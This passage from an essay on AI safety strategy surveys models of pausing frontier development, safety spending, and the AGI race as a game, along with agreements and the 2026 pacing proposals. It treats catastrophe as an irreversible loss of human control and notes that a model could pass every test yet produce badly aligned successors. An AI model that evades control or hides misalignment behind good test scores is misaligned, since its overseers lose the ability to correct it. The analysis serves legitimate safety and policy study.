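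Researchers would need several chains of models, because one might do well by luck. In some chains, humans could review the training data at every link. In others, the first model could train every later model directly, which would show how much the scores vary when errors can't accumulate from one model to the next.

Training 100 generations for such an experiment would take only about 50 hours on one graphics processor, assuming 30 minutes per model as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, plus the time to write the examples and run the tests. But models that small couldn't do what Sonnet 5 did, so researchers would have to choose between a long chain of weak models with a simple task and a short chain of models capable of real research. They could begin with the long chain, then check whether the first few generations of more capable models followed the same pattern.

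How the losses changed from link to link would be as informative as their size. If each link lost the same share, the long-run result would resemble those in the table. If the losses shrank, the models might be correcting some of the faults they inherited, as Christiano would expect of corrigible systems. If the losses grew, even good results over 20 links would be poor evidence about the next 80.

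A model's own score could also be misleading. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between self-modifying coding agents' benchmark performance and their potential for further improvement. If alignment is similar, a model could pass every test and still produce badly aligned successors. Researchers running an experiment could judge each model partly by how its successors behave five or ten generations later, but a company deciding whether to release a new model wouldn't have that information.

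## Can the research be done in time while competitors press on?

Researchers may not solve the alignment problem in time, though many people who favour adopting AI quickly expect them to solve it along the way. A company that waits for a solution may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how productive safety research would have to be for a company to keep the danger low without falling too far behind.

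### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan starts from proposals to slow down, or "pace", the leading AI companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested capping the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. It also estimated that if the leading country stopped improving its models, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

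Gan turns these ideas into two promises that a regulator might make. The first is to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, below a set limit. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed. The 12-month limit stands in for the rival, which the model doesn't otherwise include.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company puts 45% of its computing power into serving customers, 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

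Using an AI model and building a stronger one are both dangerous. A model in use can act against its developers' wishes at any time, so the total risk grows with each month of use. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows what it will be like, and that danger is the same whether the step takes a week or a year. Slowing down therefore exposes people to each model for longer, and it helps only if researchers use the time to learn something.

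At any moment the hazard is

*λ* = (hazard from the current model + hazard from advancing) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

Gan's scenario gives these figures:

1. Without any safety research, merely having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.
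2. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, which would mean an average wait of about 20 months.
3. The hazard is therefore 57 times the ceiling, and researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
4. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
5. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would have taken anyway plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

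So the research fits into the time available if it is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, it would take 34 months. No plan can keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level.

### Learning first

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not enough, because a company that spent all 30 months on safety research would never build the final model. Gan proposes that the company stop improving its models for a year and put everything into safety. After that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

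This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work. If research is fully as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of learning also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose only 4.1% of that value.

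The 13% makes the loss sound milder than it is. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and the five-year figure is low only because the services that follow are so valuable. A company with no paying customers for that long would also struggle to buy chips, yet Gan assumes that its computing power keeps growing whatever it does, and the plan depends on that growth. Someone would have to pay for it, perhaps a government or very patient investors.

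The plan also uses up the whole one-year lead. If the company could delay by only four months, the required productivity would be about 1.03 by the same calculation, slightly more than Gan assumes.

A simpler pause shows how much depends on what the company does with the computing power it frees. Suppose it stops improving its models for the first 12 months, then develops them exactly as it would have done, a year late. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where

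*H* = 1.386e^(−12*m*) + 0.00235(1 − e^(−12*m*))/*m*

and *m* is how much safety knowledge the company gains each month of the pause. The first term is the danger left in later development, and the second is the danger during the pause itself. Gan's figures give these results:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| All for customers | 57% |
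| 95% for customers, 5% for safety | 40% |
| 45% for customers, 55% for safety | 15% |
| All for safety | 9% |

Even the pause that gives everything to customers helps, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. For example, developers can learn by studying models already in use. If nobody learned anything from safety research, each of these pauses would leave the risk at about 76%, slightly higher than without a pause.

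In Gan's scenario it is better to pause at the start, whereas Bostrom recommends moving quickly and pausing late. Early models are fairly harmless, so waiting with one adds little risk, and whatever researchers learn makes every later model safer. If the company moves at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. By month 17, even a pause that put 55% of computing power into safety would increase the risk, because the company would be waiting with a model that was already very dangerous.

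Bostrom's advice works better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the takeoff period and that half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time for the pause moves to just after month 9. Even then the gain is small, with a 27% risk of catastrophe instead of 30%.

### Where the numbers come from

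Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's figures of 75%, 18 months and a one-year lead are judgements. It also judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause and calculates that safety research must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard each month. He measures everything else against this "assumed productivity".

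The 0.57 therefore comes from comparing a requirement with a guess, so we can't use it to tell whether real safety research is productive enough. Gan calls the scenario's figures "judgments, not estimates".

The answer also depends on AI's initial risk. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, the final hazard would be only about 4.4 times the same ceiling. Researchers could then bring the hazard down to the ceiling with about six months of full effort, and a productivity of 0.21 would pass the first test. Gan also tries lower risks, but he lowers the ceiling in proportion, so his answers stay the same.

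Safety research could be more or less productive than Gan assumes. According to Gan, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, believes that better models now let safety researchers get much more done. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers support Amodei's view for problems that people can already measure, but we can't tell from a better score on a deception test how much less likely a catastrophe has become. Productivity could also be lower than Gan assumes, because methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. If half of what researchers learn is lost as models become more capable, Gan's year of learning works only if safety research is more productive than he assumes.

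### How much to spend on safety

Jones considers how much money it would be worth spending on the problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But paying is sensible only if the money reduces the risk. In Jones's model, it is worth spending something if, roughly,

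*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

Here *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives. *W* is the amount people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate the removable part of the risk. *ξ* is the share of that part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

In Jones's main example, a 1% risk arrives in ten years. Half of it is avoidable, which makes *W* about 0.6, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is clearly worthwhile. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $13,000 per person a year in the United States, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

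To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of effectiveness. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third. These figures count only the lives of people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size raised the best amount in the main example to 29.5%.

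Jones and Gan assume very different risks, but both find that the case for safety research depends on how well it works. A government could reasonably start spending before it knew how effective the research would be, partly to find out. In Stanford GSB (2026), an article from the business school where he works, Jones says he doesn't know exactly how much should be spent, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

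However, more money may not speed up the research much. In Gan's scenario, raising safety's share of computing power twentyfold, from 5% to 100%, makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast. Spending that starts early is therefore worth more than a crash programme begun once the danger is close.

Companies could also do more safety research without delaying their models if they took the computing power from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking it from capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, and the company uses the extra computing power for safety mostly near the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Capabilities arrive on schedule, so the company keeps its technical lead but loses some sales.

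Slowing capability research can still be better than taking computing power from customers. This is so when customers wouldn't get the computing power that development frees up once it finishes, because they then lose less from a delay. It is also so when research takes more than about 64% of computing power. Gan notes that, in one leading company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers, so that company might do well to slow down even by this standard.

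### Racing towards a disaster

All these plans assume that a company is willing to follow them. A common objection is that restraint is futile because if one company or country holds back, another will build the dangerous system anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models this argument as a race between two competitors to build AGI.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, that deploying it costs 10, and that there is a 50% chance it is safe. If it isn't safe, both competitors lose 200. The one that deploys first can expect

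0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60

while the other can expect −100, because it suffers the same disaster without any chance of the prize. If somebody is going to deploy, it is better to be first by 40. Now suppose the disaster costs 2,000 instead. The expected results become −960 and −1,000, and being first is still better by 40. The cost of the disaster cancels out, so a worse disaster does nothing to discourage the race.

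Tan calls the resulting range the "suicide region". In the example, a competitor does better by deploying before a rival whenever AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 220. Between those figures, each competitor rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. If the loss from the disaster is 2,000, the region extends from 20 to 2,020.

The problem gets worse if each competitor thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a company believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Being first is then better by 70 if the disaster is a loss of 200, and by 250 if it is a loss of 2,000. The companies that fear catastrophe most may therefore be the most eager to win. Tan says the heads of several AI companies have justified taking part in the race this way, including Amodei, who wanted influence over the industry's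 safety standards.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar danger when many companies compete. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed, and above a critical number they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a company that stays out would still suffer if another company caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

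Limiting each company's computing power, a familiar remedy, always delays AGI in this model. But when there are only a few companies, it can also make AGI more dangerous, because they have less left over for safety. Having fewer companies with more resources each might be safer, but it would also concentrate power, which many of the experts in the risk survey feared.

### When it makes sense to hold back

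Tan's cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you don't. He acknowledges this and contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which competitors choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first.

We can see why by adding the possibility that the rival holds back to Tan's first example, where the disaster costs 200:

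| | Rival holds back | Rival will deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −60 |
| Hold back | 0 | −100 |

A company does better to deploy first if its rival is going to deploy, and much better to hold back if its rival will hold back. A company that isn't sure should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will. When the loss from the disaster is 2,000, a 4% chance is enough. So the size of the disaster affects the decision, unless the company is certain that its rival will deploy.

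The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same basic point. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement collapses unless somebody enforces it. The post argues that if AI is dangerous enough, the race is instead a "stag hunt", in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. Building alone is then worse than both sides stopping if

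*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

where *p* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, *W* is the value of winning, and *D* is the cost of losing control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, *p* has to exceed only 10%. If the two are equally large, it has to exceed 50%.

The risk of being dominated by a successful rival doesn't appear in this condition, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does affect how much each side has to trust the other. If losing to a successful rival were worse by a further 50 in the table's example, a company would need to think its rival was more likely than not to hold back, instead of 40% likely.

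This weakens the claim that restraint is futile, but it doesn't show that restraint will happen. A leader who puts the danger at 1% may still see a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that believes its rival is cheating has a reason to race even if it thinks the danger is enormous.

### Making an agreement hold

An agreement is easier to keep if each side can quickly detect cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that agree to develop AI at a reduced speed and return to full speed if either catches the other cheating. If the agreed speed is half of full speed, a firm that cheats for six months before being detected gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, compared with one month if it is detected after two.

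If the danger is small compared with the value of a lead, no agreement holds, however quickly the firms detect cheating. If the danger is great enough, an agreement can hold even when detection is slow. Between these extremes, whether an agreement holds depends on how long detection takes. So an agreement could fail because the participants don't believe the danger is serious, even if inspectors do their job perfectly.

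Inspectors could check compliance with some rules more easily than others. Gan notes that large amounts of computing power are detectable, and that outsiders can distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, because the same experiment may serve both. A country could promise to do only safety research during a pause and quietly use the time to improve its models.

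Tan warns that good monitoring can also start a final sprint. While the rival is years behind, the leader can take its time. But once a country learns that its rival is nearly ready, it may deploy an unsafe system immediately to avoid losing. He therefore suggests making victory less valuable, for example with a treaty that guarantees the loser part of the economic gains. If the loser receives a share *S*, the advantage of being first in the original example falls to

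(1 − 2*S*) × 50 − 10

which reaches zero when *S* is 40%.

A regulator could achieve the same by making the first company put up a deposit that it loses if its system is unsafe. If the company had an even chance of losing it, a deposit of 80 would remove the advantage. Tan calculates that a deposit of twice the cost of the disaster would make a private company as cautious as society should want it to be, but admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster is the end of civilisation. Prize-sharing could fail because a country that has just gained overwhelming power might refuse to share it, whereas the regulator would already hold the deposit.

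### Pacing proposals in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued, according to Gan's summary, that slower progress in capabilities could give researchers a year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). That is about as much time as Gan's scenario requires, but only if researchers are productive enough and the company keeps its lead while they work.

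Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators inside the company, whatever its competitors did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that pacing was needed and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Altman's response fits the finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a company can lead its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach. It is hard to reconcile with the view that competitors ignore one another's restraint.

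But accepting evaluators may slow a company only slightly, so a rival that matches this commitment might not match a year's delay. It is also hard to make such commitments credible. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over four years. In May 2024, as Tan notes, it disbanded its Superalignment team. A law that applied to every company would be easier to rely on than a pledge.

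Companies may even want such a law. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the UChicago Harris article that common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. A company can therefore sincerely call for regulation while racing as fast as it can. The public also seems to support such a law, at least in the United States. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that in a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly.

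American rules wouldn't bind China, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. It also estimates that the rival would need a year to catch up, which leaves room for one substantial pause. After that, the leader would have to reach an agreement with the rival or accept falling behind.

### Pausing development while using AI

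A pause in development doesn't have to reduce adoption. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals is to stop improving the most capable models for a time and use all the computing power to serve customers. Hospitals and businesses could then make more use of today's AI. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%.

The safest plans take services away from customers only because customers and safety researchers need the same chips. When a hospital gives up its dictation software, the AI company gets some computing power back, but may well use it to build a stronger model. The hospital's decision would help safety research only if a rule or a promise directed that computing power there, although it would also slightly reduce the company's income.

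The argument that others will go ahead anyway is also weaker for adoption. Tan's competitors race because whoever comes second gets almost nothing. A hospital that waits two years for dictation software loses two years of benefits, but it can then buy a better version without having lost its patients to a rival. Ordinary businesses face more pressure, since a slower firm may lose customers to a rival that uses AI. Armed forces are in a situation even closer to Tan's race.

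Stopping development wouldn't prevent existing software from doing harm. But if the models stopped changing for a year, regulators could learn more about one generation before the next arrived, which would make it easier to set a limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap on adoption. People would also have more time to find out whether they could still do without the systems they had adopted.
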